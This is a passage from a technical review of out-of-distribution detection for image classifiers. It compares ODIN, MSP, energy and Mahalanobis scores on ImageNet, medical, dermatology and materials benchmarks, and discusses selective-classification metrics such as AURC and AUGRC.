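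*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) tests ODIN on two image sets that it treats as OOD, although both contain only known classes. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of photographs collected by following ImageNet's original process. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings, and the paper uses only the ObjectNet classes that are also in ImageNet.

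| Classifier | ODIN's AUROC, ImageNet-V2 | ODIN's AUROC, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 62.3% | 88.9% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 58.8% | 88.8% |

These results provide little evidence about ODIN as a method distinct from MSP. Tuning set the perturbation to zero in all four cases and the temperature to 1 in three of them, which reduces ODIN to plain MSP in those three. The exception was DeiT-Tiny on ObjectNet, with a temperature of 10.

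Researchers disagree about whether a high AUROC is desirable here. Some want a detector to find new classes, which would make every flag on these two sets a false alarm. ODIN's result on ObjectNet would then be a fault, and its near-chance result on ImageNet-V2 would be what users want. Others want a detector to flag whatever the classifier gets wrong. They would consider it sensible to flag most of ObjectNet, because DeiT-Tiny labelled only 15% of its images correctly, compared with 58% for ImageNet-V2.

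### Is Fi-ImageNet-1k too hard?

A reasonable objection to Fi-ImageNet-1k is that its images are unusually difficult, since each one had already misled the people who checked the original labels. They make up only 1.3% of the validation set, and a working system will also meet unfamiliar objects that look nothing like its known classes. An FPR95 of 64.4% therefore does not estimate the share of unfamiliar images a detector would miss in ordinary use.

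The difficulty extends beyond near-identical species and machines. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a score that compares an image only with the known class names. Averaged over the eight vision-language models, its FPR95 was 83.1% for the close relatives and 75.6% for the other images. On NINCO, its FPR95 was 60.9%.

The selection is also fairer to detectors than ImageNet-O's. Candidate images were chosen based on people's mistakes rather than one classifier's output, so the set is not designed to defeat a particular score. The annotators also left out images they could not identify, which removed many of the most confusing ones.

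How much these images matter depends on how often a system receives similar ones. With EVA02-L, Mahalanobis++ missed 5.8% of OpenImage-O and 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. If one in ten unfamiliar inputs resembled the second set and the rest resembled the first, the detector would miss about 11.7% overall, and more than half of those misses would come from that tenth. In a wildlife survey, where most unfamiliar animals resemble some known species, the share of difficult inputs could be far higher.

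## Tissue images and materials: detectors that reverse or fall to chance

The ImageNet tests all use photographs of ordinary scenes and objects. A detector that does well on these can fail on other kinds of data, and may even rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than known ones. *SABRE*, a study from August 2026, shows such a reversal by running the same detectors on photographs and on microscope images of tissue.

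### One encoder, photographs and tissue

The main experiment used the image encoder of a CLIP model, ViT-B/16, without retraining it. The familiar photographs came from 100 ImageNet classes, and the familiar tissue images showed five types found in colorectal cancer samples: fat, muscle, normal lining, tumour and the connective tissue around a tumour. The unfamiliar tissue images showed debris, mucus or lymphocytes, which are immune cells. Each test compared 250 familiar images with 250 unfamiliar ones.

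The table lists AUROC in per cent for three of the nine detectors. The third column gives results for the same colorectal tissue types from other patients, with different scanners and staining.

| Detector | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | Colorectal tissue | Colorectal tissue, other patients | Stomach tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.9 | 29.9 | 34.9 | 40.5 |
| Energy | 98.5 | 43.6 | 67.7 | 51.4 |
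| Mahalanobis | 93.1 | 79.6 | 70.8 | 53.5 |

The energy score, which depends on the overall level of the logits, was the best of the nine detectors on iNaturalist but fell below chance on the first tissue set. The Mahalanobis score, based on distance to the nearest class average, lost 13.5 points but remained useful. On stomach tissue, no detector did much better than guessing.

How far MSP and energy fall depends on the encoder. On the first tissue set, MSP reached 49.3%, 65.3% and 56.6% with three other general-purpose encoders, and energy reached 60% to 70%. Both were weak, but neither was clearly reversed. The Mahalanobis score beat them with all three encoders, reaching 81% to 86%. The change in the best detector between photographs and tissue is therefore better supported than the deep reversal, which occurs mostly with ViT-B/16.

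The paper is also unclear about what MSP measured. One part describes a small classifier trained on the encoder's features, and another describes the similarity between an image and the class names. If the second is right, CLIP's poor grasp of phrases such as "cancer-associated stroma" may have caused part of the failure.

### What an AUROC below 50% means

Eight invented scores show the effect of a reversal. High scores mean familiar, as with MSP.

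| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Four familiar tissue images | 0.70, 0.55, 0.50, 0.40 |
| Four unfamiliar tissue images | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 |

The familiar image scores higher in only four of the 16 possible pairs, so AUROC is 25%. With a threshold of 0.52, the detector flags two familiar images and one unfamiliar image, and accepts two familiar images and three unfamiliar ones.

This detector raises the share of unfamiliar images among those the classifier labels to 60%, from 50% without a detector. A reviewer finds one unfamiliar image among the three flagged, while three picked at random would contain 1.5 on average. The detector has wasted the reviewer's time and made the accepted images less trustworthy, yet users may trust them more because they have passed a check.

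A conformal threshold would not reveal the problem, because its guarantee covers only false alarms and holds for any score. Reversing the sign of the score would raise MSP's AUROC to 70.1% on tissue but lower it to 12.1% on iNaturalist. The developer has to find out whether higher scores indicate in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs in the domain where the system will be used.

### Weights from a labelled sample

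The remedy in *SABRE* is to measure every detector on a small sample from that domain, with labels for which images are familiar. Each detector then gets the weight

$$w = \max(0,\; 2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1)$$

where AUROC is a fraction between 0 and 1. A perfect detector gets a weight of 1, and one at or below chance gets 0. The AUROCs in the first table would give these weights:

| Detector | Weight on iNaturalist | Weight on colorectal tissue |
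|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.758 | 0 (from −0.402) |
| Energy | 0.970 | 0 (from −0.128) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.862 | 0.592 |

The weights in the experiment came from 150 labelled images that were not in the test set. On colorectal tissue, the Mahalanobis score received a weight of 0.48, and MSP and energy each received 0.

To combine detectors with different scales, the system replaces each score with the share of familiar calibration images that the detector scored as less unusual, so high values mean unfamiliar. It then takes a weighted average. Suppose an unfamiliar image gets 0.20 from energy and 0.90 from Mahalanobis, and a familiar image gets 0.80 and 0.40. With equal weights, the unfamiliar image averages 0.55 and the familiar one 0.60, which is the wrong order. Giving energy a weight of 0 corrects the order, with averages of 0.90 and 0.40.

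### Language-model agents and random selection

The full system also includes three agents based on small language models. One chooses up to three detectors for each image, one summarises the detectors' results, and one records past mistakes and supplies the weights, which are calculated with the formula rather than generated by a language model.

On colorectal tissue, the first two agents reached an AUROC of only 51.8% when all the detectors they chose had equal weight. Adding the measured weights raised it to 76.3%. Several controls show how much of this result depends on the agents:

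| Method | AUROC | Detectors run per image |
|---|---|---|
| All nine detectors, equal weights | 68.6% | 9 |
| All nine detectors, measured weights | 78.7% | 9 |
| Random selection, measured weights | 76.6% | 2.3 |
| Agents, measured weights | 76.3% | 2.6 |
| Best single detector, chosen in hindsight | 79.9% | 1 |

Random selection with the same weights did as well as the agents, so the improvement came from measuring the detectors. Both the agents and random selection use less computation than running all nine detectors.

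An even simpler method would use only the detector with the highest AUROC on the labelled sample. On this tissue, the Mahalanobis score and a close variant of it tied for the highest weight. Either would probably have done about as well as the weighted combination, while running only one detector per image and no language model.

### The cost of labelled unfamiliar examples

The remedy needs labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs from the deployment domain. In the main experiment, 75 of the 150 calibration images were unfamiliar. A hospital may have plenty of images of known tissue types but none of the unfamiliar types its classifier will receive by mistake. If it does have such images, it could also train a classifier directly to recognise those types.

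The labelled sample can be small. Test AUROC was 78.1% with 50 images and 75.7% with 250. But small samples make the weights noisy. With 25 familiar and 25 unfamiliar images, the standard error of an AUROC near 50% is about 8 percentage points, so a detector slightly below chance can easily score above it. In the run with 100 labelled images, the system excluded only three of the four reversed detectors.

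A larger uncertainty is whether weights measured on mucus and debris would suit other unfamiliar inputs, such as a rare tumour or a damaged slide. The calibration and test images were different, but they came from the same domain and used the same division into known and unknown tissue types. ODIN was originally tuned in a similar way, on images from each OOD set in the test.

### ODIN on tumour cells, surgery and brain scans

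In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained three medical image classifiers and used them to test ODIN and 23 other post-hoc detectors. The first separates dividing tumour cells from lookalikes and other tissue, the second recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people.

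The near OOD sets include other cancers, other operations and brain scans showing strokes or tumours. The far sets contain clearly different subjects, such as eye surgery for the instrument classifier and heart scans for the brain classifier. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with the near result first.

| Detector | Tumour cells | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.9 / 80.9 | 50.2 / 32.5 | 53.5 / 78.5 |
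| ODIN | 61.4 / 85.1 | 41.8 / 71.8 | 59.5 / 58.6 |
| Energy | 56.9 / 84.5 | 40.2 / 34.3 | 49.4 / 69.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.2 / 90.9 | 76.5 / 51.5 | 96.2 / 100.0 |
| ViM | 62.7 / 84.8 | 81.1 / 55.3 | 98.4 / 100.0 |

ODIN averaged 54.2% over the three near tests, only one point above MSP, and ranked 15th of the 24 detectors. The Mahalanobis score averaged 78.6% and ViM 80.7%. As on colorectal tissue, scores based on features generally did better than those based only on logits, but even they were close to chance on the far surgery images.

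The surgery test shows how a reversal can arise. One of its near sets contains robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. The classifier often labelled them "grasper", with an average probability of 94%, compared with 79% for its "grasper" predictions on familiar images. Gutbrod and colleagues found that most of the robotic images also lay near the grasper class in feature space. They suggest that the classifier tends to assign this label to instruments that don't clearly belong to another class.

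On these robotic images, AUROC was 34.6% for MSP and 18.6% for ODIN. On pictures of bowel polyps, it was 28.5% for MSP and 83.5% for ODIN. The tuning procedure had chosen a temperature of 1 for this classifier, so ODIN differed from MSP only in its perturbation of 0.0014. That small change to the pixels worsened the reversal on the robotic images and corrected the one on the polyps. A developer who tested ODIN only on polyps would therefore miss its failure on robotic instruments.

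The benchmark also reports an FPR95 of 100% for ODIN on the robotic images. The paper's definition of FPR95 is ambiguous, but the published surgery figures are multiples of 1/427 and there were 427 familiar test images, so the figures must be false-alarm rates on familiar images. ODIN would therefore have to flag every familiar image to catch 95% of the robotic ones.

The best detector overall combines Mahalanobis distances from all layers of the network and averaged 96.1% on the near tests. Much of this success comes from recognising changes in equipment. Five of the seven near sets for tumour cells differ from the familiar images in scanner or staining, and the detector's AUROC was about 99% or higher on these. The other two show different cancers but came from the same laboratory and scanner as the familiar images, and it reached only 71.5% and 73.8% on them. The detector would therefore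 be much more reliable for noticing a new scanner than a new cancer.

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest why features work better here than on ImageNet. Their tissue and surgery images vary less in brightness than ImageNet photographs, and the classifiers have few classes, so familiar images may form tighter groups in feature space. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct the features of familiar medical images and scored new images by the Mahalanobis distance of the reconstruction errors. Across three types of medical imaging, this method did better than established scores based on confidence, distance or reconstruction.

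### ODIN on unfamiliar skin diseases

Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, tested ODIN on a 121-layer DenseNet. They trained the network on images of skin lesions taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and held out the two rarest of eight diagnoses as unfamiliar diseases. They also used OOD images from ordinary cameras and phones, which had more noise and uneven lighting.

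To test ODIN on each kind of shift, they tuned it on data from the other, so it couldn't benefit from having seen the kind of image it was tested on. The last column of AUROCs is for their own detector, subset scanning, which looks for groups of neurons with unusual activity.

| Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN | Subset scanning with strong perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatofibroma (held out) | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.6% |
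| Vascular lesions (held out) | 73.2% | 65.3% | 40.4% |
| Camera and phone photographs | 74.4% | 74.5% | 91.0% |

ODIN did about 8 points worse than MSP on both new diseases and no better on the photographs. Tuning had set the perturbation to zero for the photographs, so that result only tests the temperature. Kim and colleagues suggest that the perturbation blurs features that distinguish the diseases. But the perturbation in the disease tests was only 0.0002, and ODIN's temperature of 5 in those tests could explain some or all of the loss.

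Subset scanning had the best result on the photographs, 91.0%, but fell below chance on the new diseases. A clinic that chose it for its result on photographs would have a detector that can flag images from the wrong camera but tends to rank new diseases as more familiar than known ones.

The researchers also divided the unfamiliar images by estimated skin tone. ODIN's AUROC for vascular lesions was 89.4% on dark skin and 64.0% on light skin. The higher figure is based on nine images, and ODIN may be responding to skin tone instead of disease, because the training data contain few patients with dark skin. The difference therefore isn't evidence that ODIN serves these patients better. If it is responding to skin tone, it would also raise more false alarms for them when they have a disease the classifier knows.

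### Materials with almost no detectable difference

In the colorectal test, at least one detector worked, so a labelled sample could help find it. *MOOD*, a benchmark for materials research, examines a domain where usually none does. Its networks treat a crystal as a set of connected atoms and predict a physical property, such as its refractive index. Laboratories use such predictions to decide which new materials to simulate or make, so unfamiliar inputs are expected.

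The researchers divided crystals in 15 ways, for example by whether they contained oxygen or had a cubic structure. They trained on the larger group and used the smaller one as unfamiliar inputs. They combined these divisions with five properties and four network designs. After they dropped groups that were too small, 264 settings remained.

Each network outputs a single number, with no classes or logits, so MSP, energy and ODIN have no direct equivalent. The benchmark instead tests 15 detectors that use the network's features, including nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores. All 15 had a median AUROC within 1 percentage point of 50%. The detector with the highest mean AUROC, 53.1%, measures how closely a crystal's features point in the same direction as those of its nearest training example. The weights from *SABRE* would be close to zero for nearly every detector here.

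To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the same features, using labels that marked each crystal as familiar or unfamiliar. This tests whether the features contain information that separates the two groups, but the classifier is not a usable detector because it needs examples of the unfamiliar group. The table gives mean AUROCs in per cent.

| Predicted property | Classifier trained with labels | Best detector | Mean of 15 detectors |
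|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 59.9 | 56.9 | 52.2 |
| Resistance to shearing | 60.0 | 56.0 | 52.4 |
| Resistance to compression | 49.4 | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Vibration frequency | 49.9 | 50.6 | 50.2 |

For the first two properties, the features contain some information that the detectors miss, and in some settings the trained classifier was almost perfect. For the other three, even the trained classifier performed at chance. A larger neural network gave nearly identical results, so the classifier's simplicity probably does not explain the chance performance.

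The explanation in *MOOD* resembles the one Li and colleagues gave for image classifiers, that a network need not keep information its task does not require. A crystal's refractive index depends strongly on which elements it contains, so a network that predicts it has to preserve differences between oxides and other materials. Resistance to compression depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness. Two crystals with different elements can match on both, and the network can then give them similar features. In the last three tasks, the trained classifier stayed close to chance even when the two groups had very different compositions. The network had not kept the difference, so no detector that uses only its features could recover it.

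The evidence that better detectors would help is weaker for the first two properties. The trained classifier beat the average detector by almost 8 points but the best one by only 3 to 4. The smaller gap does not meet the study's 5-point criterion for concluding that the detectors are the main obstacle.

Some of the supposedly unfamiliar groups were also fairly similar to the training data. Highly symmetrical crystals often lie near its centre, and most of the perovskites are so alike that dividing them changes little. One network's average error in predicting refractive index was 0.16 on crystals with a perovskite formula and 0.50 on familiar crystals, so flagging the former would have rejected some of its best predictions.

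These easy groups explain only a small part of the failure. The networks made larger errors on the unfamiliar group in 153 of the 264 settings, and in those settings the best detector's mean AUROC was only 54.9%. The researchers also tested two detectors on two of the properties, using three ways of dividing the data from an earlier materials study, and the mean AUROCs were between 49.8% and 54.7%.

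## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers: scoring detectors by the errors they prevent

A detector that flagged the supposedly unfamiliar perovskites in the materials tests would have rejected some of one network's best predictions. Researchers who want detectors to find inputs from another distribution would call that a success, but those who want them to find wrong answers would call it a failure.

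### The case for each view

A direct argument for finding wrong answers comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs it answers correctly:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal detector accepts every input $x$ for which the model gives the right answer, $\Omega(x)$, and rejects all others. This task is called out-of-model-scope detection.

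They illustrate the difference with CIFAR-10 images at several levels of brightness. A 34-layer ResNet labels 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. There is no obvious factor at which the images become out-of-distribution. If a developer counts images as out-of-distribution from a factor of 2, a perfect OOD detector rejects all the images at that factor, although the classifier labels four out of five correctly. It also accepts the 6.3% of original images that the classifier gets wrong. Scope is not ambiguous in this way, and anyone with labelled test images can measure it.

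Guérin and colleagues then compared six detectors in 54 scenarios, using two network designs and 27 OOD sets of new classes, altered images and adversarial examples. They found that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing detectors by these results doesn't show which one catches the most errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses their definition to study thresholds. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to aircraft that land by camera.

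By contrast, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) deliberately separates the decision to reject an input from the classifier's answer. If an input lies outside the source distribution, the answer may be unreliable even when it is right. The best support for this view is that accuracy measured on familiar data gives no assurance about other data. A classifier that copes with brighter images may fail on another, untested change. Retraining the classifier also changes its scope but not the definition of OOD.

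When inputs come from new classes, detecting unfamiliar inputs is nearly the same as detecting wrong answers, because none of the known labels can be right. Guérin and colleagues accept this, but an OOD detector still lets through wrong answers on familiar inputs.

Other definitions fall in between. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) defines OOD by both the input distribution and the model. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) counts an input as in-distribution only if it resembles the training images that the classifier labels as a person would. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but for inputs whose internal representation in the network lacks the features on which its prediction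 normally relies, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident.

### One hundred inputs

Flagging unfamiliar inputs and flagging wrong answers can be very different goals. In an invented example, a classifier receives 80 familiar inputs and 20 unfamiliar ones, most of which show known classes in a changed style. It gets 20 of the 100 wrong. Detectors A and B each flag 20 inputs.

| Inputs | Number | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
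|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, answered correctly | 68 | 0 | 2 |
| Familiar, answered wrongly | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar, answered correctly | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar, answered wrongly | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Detector A flags all 20 unfamiliar inputs and raises no false alarms, so its AUROC is 100%. Detector B flags only 9 of them, and its AUROC is 65.6% if ties between two flagged or two accepted inputs count as half. But B prevents 16 of the 20 errors, while A prevents 8. Each detector accepts 80 answers, of which 12 are wrong with A and 4 with B.

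The result depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are. If all 20 showed new classes, the classifier would get every one wrong, and A would prevent 20 errors with 20 flags, the most that any detector could prevent with that number. The choice between the two goals therefore matters most when a system often receives known classes in changed conditions, or when its classifier makes many mistakes on familiar inputs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that known classes do appear in changed conditions in most applications.

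### Refusing the least certain inputs

Selective classification is an older approach based on the classifier's errors. The classifier answers only when a confidence score is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example, both detectors give 80% coverage, but selective risk is 15% for A and 5% for B. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves from strict to lenient gives a risk–coverage curve.

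A developer can also choose the acceptable risk first. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does this for software that identifies molecules from their mass spectra. An algorithm sets the threshold from a target error rate and a confidence level, and the better score is the one that lets the software answer more inputs at the same target. The threshold resembles a conformal one, but it limits wrong answers instead of false alarms, so the developer needs correct labels. Like the conformal guarantee, this limit can fail if the inputs change.

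### AURC and AUGRC

Two measures summarise performance over all thresholds. Sort $N$ test inputs from most to least confident, and let $E_k$ be the number of wrong answers among the first $k$. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{E_k}{k}, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{E_k}{N}$$

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the mean selective risk over evenly spaced coverages. AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, is the average rate of undetected errors, which divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. Lower values are better for both.

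Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) introduced AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They object to AURC mainly because it gives too much weight to a few confident errors. The next table shows this for two invented rankings of ten answers, three wrong (W) and seven right (R). The last column is the AUROC for errors, the probability that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one.

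| Most confident first | AURC | AUGRC | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| W R R R R R R R W W | 0.324 | 0.130 | 67% |
| R R R R W W W R R R | 0.197 | 0.150 | 57% |

The first ranking is better by AUGRC and AUROC, but the second is much better by AURC. The single error at the top adds 0.293 to the first ranking's AURC, because it counts as 1/1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on.

Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 where the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking had the better AURC. A handful of confident errors, out of 446 in total, had raised the other method's AURC. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may also amplify mistakes in the test labels. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

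A developer who intends to answer only the easiest cases may still prefer the ranking that AURC favors. At 40% coverage, the first ranking has one error in four answers and the second has none, but at 80% coverage, the first has one error in eight and the second has three.

On a large test set, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC for errors:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

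A system with an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 85% has an area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) of 0.0185. With an accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 80%, the AUGRC falls to about 0.011. The second system has the worse detector, but it lets fewer wrong answers through because its classifier makes fewer mistakes.

### Rejecting unfamiliar and misclassified inputs together

A working system usually needs to reject both new classes and its own likely mistakes. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the best way to do so. They assume a limit on the share of inputs the system may reject, and a weight $c_{\text{fn}}$ that sets how much worse it is to accept an unfamiliar input than a wrong answer on a familiar one. The goal is to minimise

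$$(1-c_{\text{fn}})\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{wrong, accepted}) + c_{\text{fn}}\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted})$$

$P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the familiar and unfamiliar distributions. The limit on rejections can be replaced by a cost $c_{\text{in}}$ for rejecting a familiar input. Accepting an unfamiliar input then costs $c_{\text{out}}$, and accepting a wrong answer on a familiar one costs $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$. For each input, the system compares the expected cost of accepting with that of rejecting. Dividing both by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the optimal rule, which is to reject $x$ if

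$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\left(1-\max_k P_{\text{in}}(k \mid x)\right) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The first term is large when the classifier is unsure of the label. The second is large when the input is more typical of unfamiliar data than of familiar data. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}} = 0.3$, four invented images give these results:

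| Image | Top probability | $P_{\text{out}}/P_{\text{in}}$ | First term | Second term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.025 | accept |
| Blurry cat or dog | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.015 | 0.265 | reject |
| Aeroplane labelled "cat" | 0.98 | 3.00 | 0.010 | 0.900 | 0.910 | reject |
| Fox labelled "dog" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.220 | reject |

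MSP alone would accept the aeroplane. For the fox, neither term exceeds 0.2, but their sum does. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) instead takes the lower of the two confidence values, so two mild warnings don't add up. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that several ways of stating the joint problem lead to the same class of optimal strategies.

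MSP can also be uninformative about new classes. In an example from a 2023 preprint by Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, an image is equally likely to belong to each known class. With three known classes, its MSP is 1/3 whether the chance that it shows a new class is 1% or 90%.

In practice, nobody knows $P_{\text{out}}$, so Narasimhan and colleagues substitute existing scores for the two quantities. They compared their rule with SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies transformed versions of the scores instead of adding them. Both methods used MSP and the residual score that ViM turns into an extra logit. The classifier was a 101-layer ResNet for ImageNet, and half of the test images were unfamiliar. The table gives the area under a risk–coverage curve that counts accepted unfamiliar images as errors, with $c_{\text{fn}} = 0.75$. Lower values are better.

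| OOD set | MSP | SIRC | Optimal rule with estimated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| Scenes (Places) | 0.227 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The new rule did better than both alternatives on five of eight sets and worse than both on three. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to OOD scores that work poorly on those sets. The rule is optimal only with the true probabilities, and a bad estimate of the second term can make it perform worse than a rule that ignores that term. The measure also divides by the number of accepted inputs, so the objection to AURC applies to it.

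### Which scores led under which shift

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked about twenty scores and many variants by AURC and AUGRC. ODIN was not among the scores. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet as familiar data. They trained one classifier, a 13-layer network called VGG-13, from scratch and adapted the other, a vision transformer (ViT) that processes an image as a sequence of patches, from a large pretrained model.

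They grouped the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the familiar images in the feature space of a CLIP model. The labels therefore depend on the familiar data. For example, SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is mid for the CIFAR datasets but far for Tiny ImageNet.

The statistical analysis has three steps. A Friedman test ranks the scores within each combination of dataset, training method and measure, and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Pairwise tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, then show which scores differ from each other. Finally, an algorithm lists the largest groups of scores with no statistically detectable differences between them. The analysis therefore identifies a leading group rather than a single best score, which might rank first by chance.

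| Task | Leaders with VGG-13 | Leaders with the ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | MSP, GEN | MSP, GEN and two similar scores |
| Near OOD | Energy, highest logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Mid and far OOD | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

GEN measures how spread out the softmax probabilities are. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the image's similarity to the nearest training images. fDBD uses the distance to the boundaries between classes, and CTM uses the angle between an image's features and the closest class direction. Kernel PCA measures how poorly the main patterns in the training features can reconstruct a new image's features.

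Simple probability scores were best at finding ordinary mistakes with both classifiers, while other scores did better on unfamiliar images. This supports using two scores, as the optimal rule does. GradNorm's success with the ViT may not carry over to other networks. In the OpenOOD comparison, which used a ResNet-18, its AUROC was close to 50% on near images for CIFAR-10.

In the OOD tests, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier left out familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled, so that no score would be rewarded for flagging ordinary errors. The only errors left are unfamiliar images. By the formula above, AUGRC then ranks scores for one classifier and one OOD set in the same order as AUROC. These tests therefore measure how well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs, even though AUGRC was designed for errors.

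The AUGRC values also can't be compared across OOD sets of different sizes. For CIFAR-10, the best value without repeated random runs of the network was worse on SVHN (0.287) than on CIFAR-100 (0.163), but the detectors were closer to perfect on SVHN. The standard SVHN test set has 26,032 images, against at most 10,000 familiar ones, so even a perfect detector would have an AUGRC of at least 0.26 on it, compared with 0.125 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100.

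### The "wrong questions" argument

The optimal rule requires the ratio $P_{\text{out}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$. Li and colleagues reject both feature-based and logit-based scores as substitutes for this ratio, and their experiments show where the errors of each kind of score come from. They still agree with OOD researchers that a detector should determine whether an input comes from another distribution.

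For feature-based scores, they divided the errors by cause. As in the materials tests, they trained a linear classifier on labelled features of familiar and unfamiliar images, and treated its remaining error as unavoidable. This error was over 5 percentage points of AUROC for ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, even with a very large network pretrained on internet images. "Unavoidable" is a little too strong, since a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one can't.

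A second cause is that distance scores include many irrelevant directions in feature space. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on the plants and animals of iNaturalist, so a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive can't choose the directions in advance.

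Logit-based scores do badly on ambiguous familiar images. When Li and colleagues used only ImageNet photographs containing several known objects as the familiar data, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 60%. The classifiers also assigned as much confidence to pictures of striped textures as to familiar images, and detection of these pictures was close to chance.

They found the same problem in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on familiar examples, but a detector using its uncertainty scores missed over 95% of examples from SNLI, a different collection. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. If the model answers those examples correctly, accepting them is a failure only when the goal is to detect a change of source, and Guérin and colleagues would count it as a success.

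Generative models, which learn the distribution of familiar data, don't solve the problem either. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns the same probability density to −2 and 2, although −2 is far more likely to be familiar. Ranking values by this density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating higher values as less familiar gives 92.1%, because the ratio $P_{\text{out}}/P_{\text{in}}$ rises with the value.

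The most natural remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else, but the examples in that class must resemble the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will receive later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

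Narasimhan and colleagues' experiments with unlabelled data show the same dependence. They trained a version of their method on CIFAR-100 and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. The table gives the same area as before, and lower is better.

| Unfamiliar images in the mixture | Tested on Places | Tested on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| No mixture (residual score) | 0.324 | 0.205 |
| 90%, random images | 0.305 | 0.289 |
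| 90%, Open Images photographs | 0.182 | 0.315 |
| 10%, from the test collection | 0.199 | 0.221 |

Using Open Images photographs greatly improved results on scenes but gave worse results on house numbers than using no unfamiliar images. For house numbers, a mixture with only 10% of the right kind of image worked much better than one with 90% of another kind.

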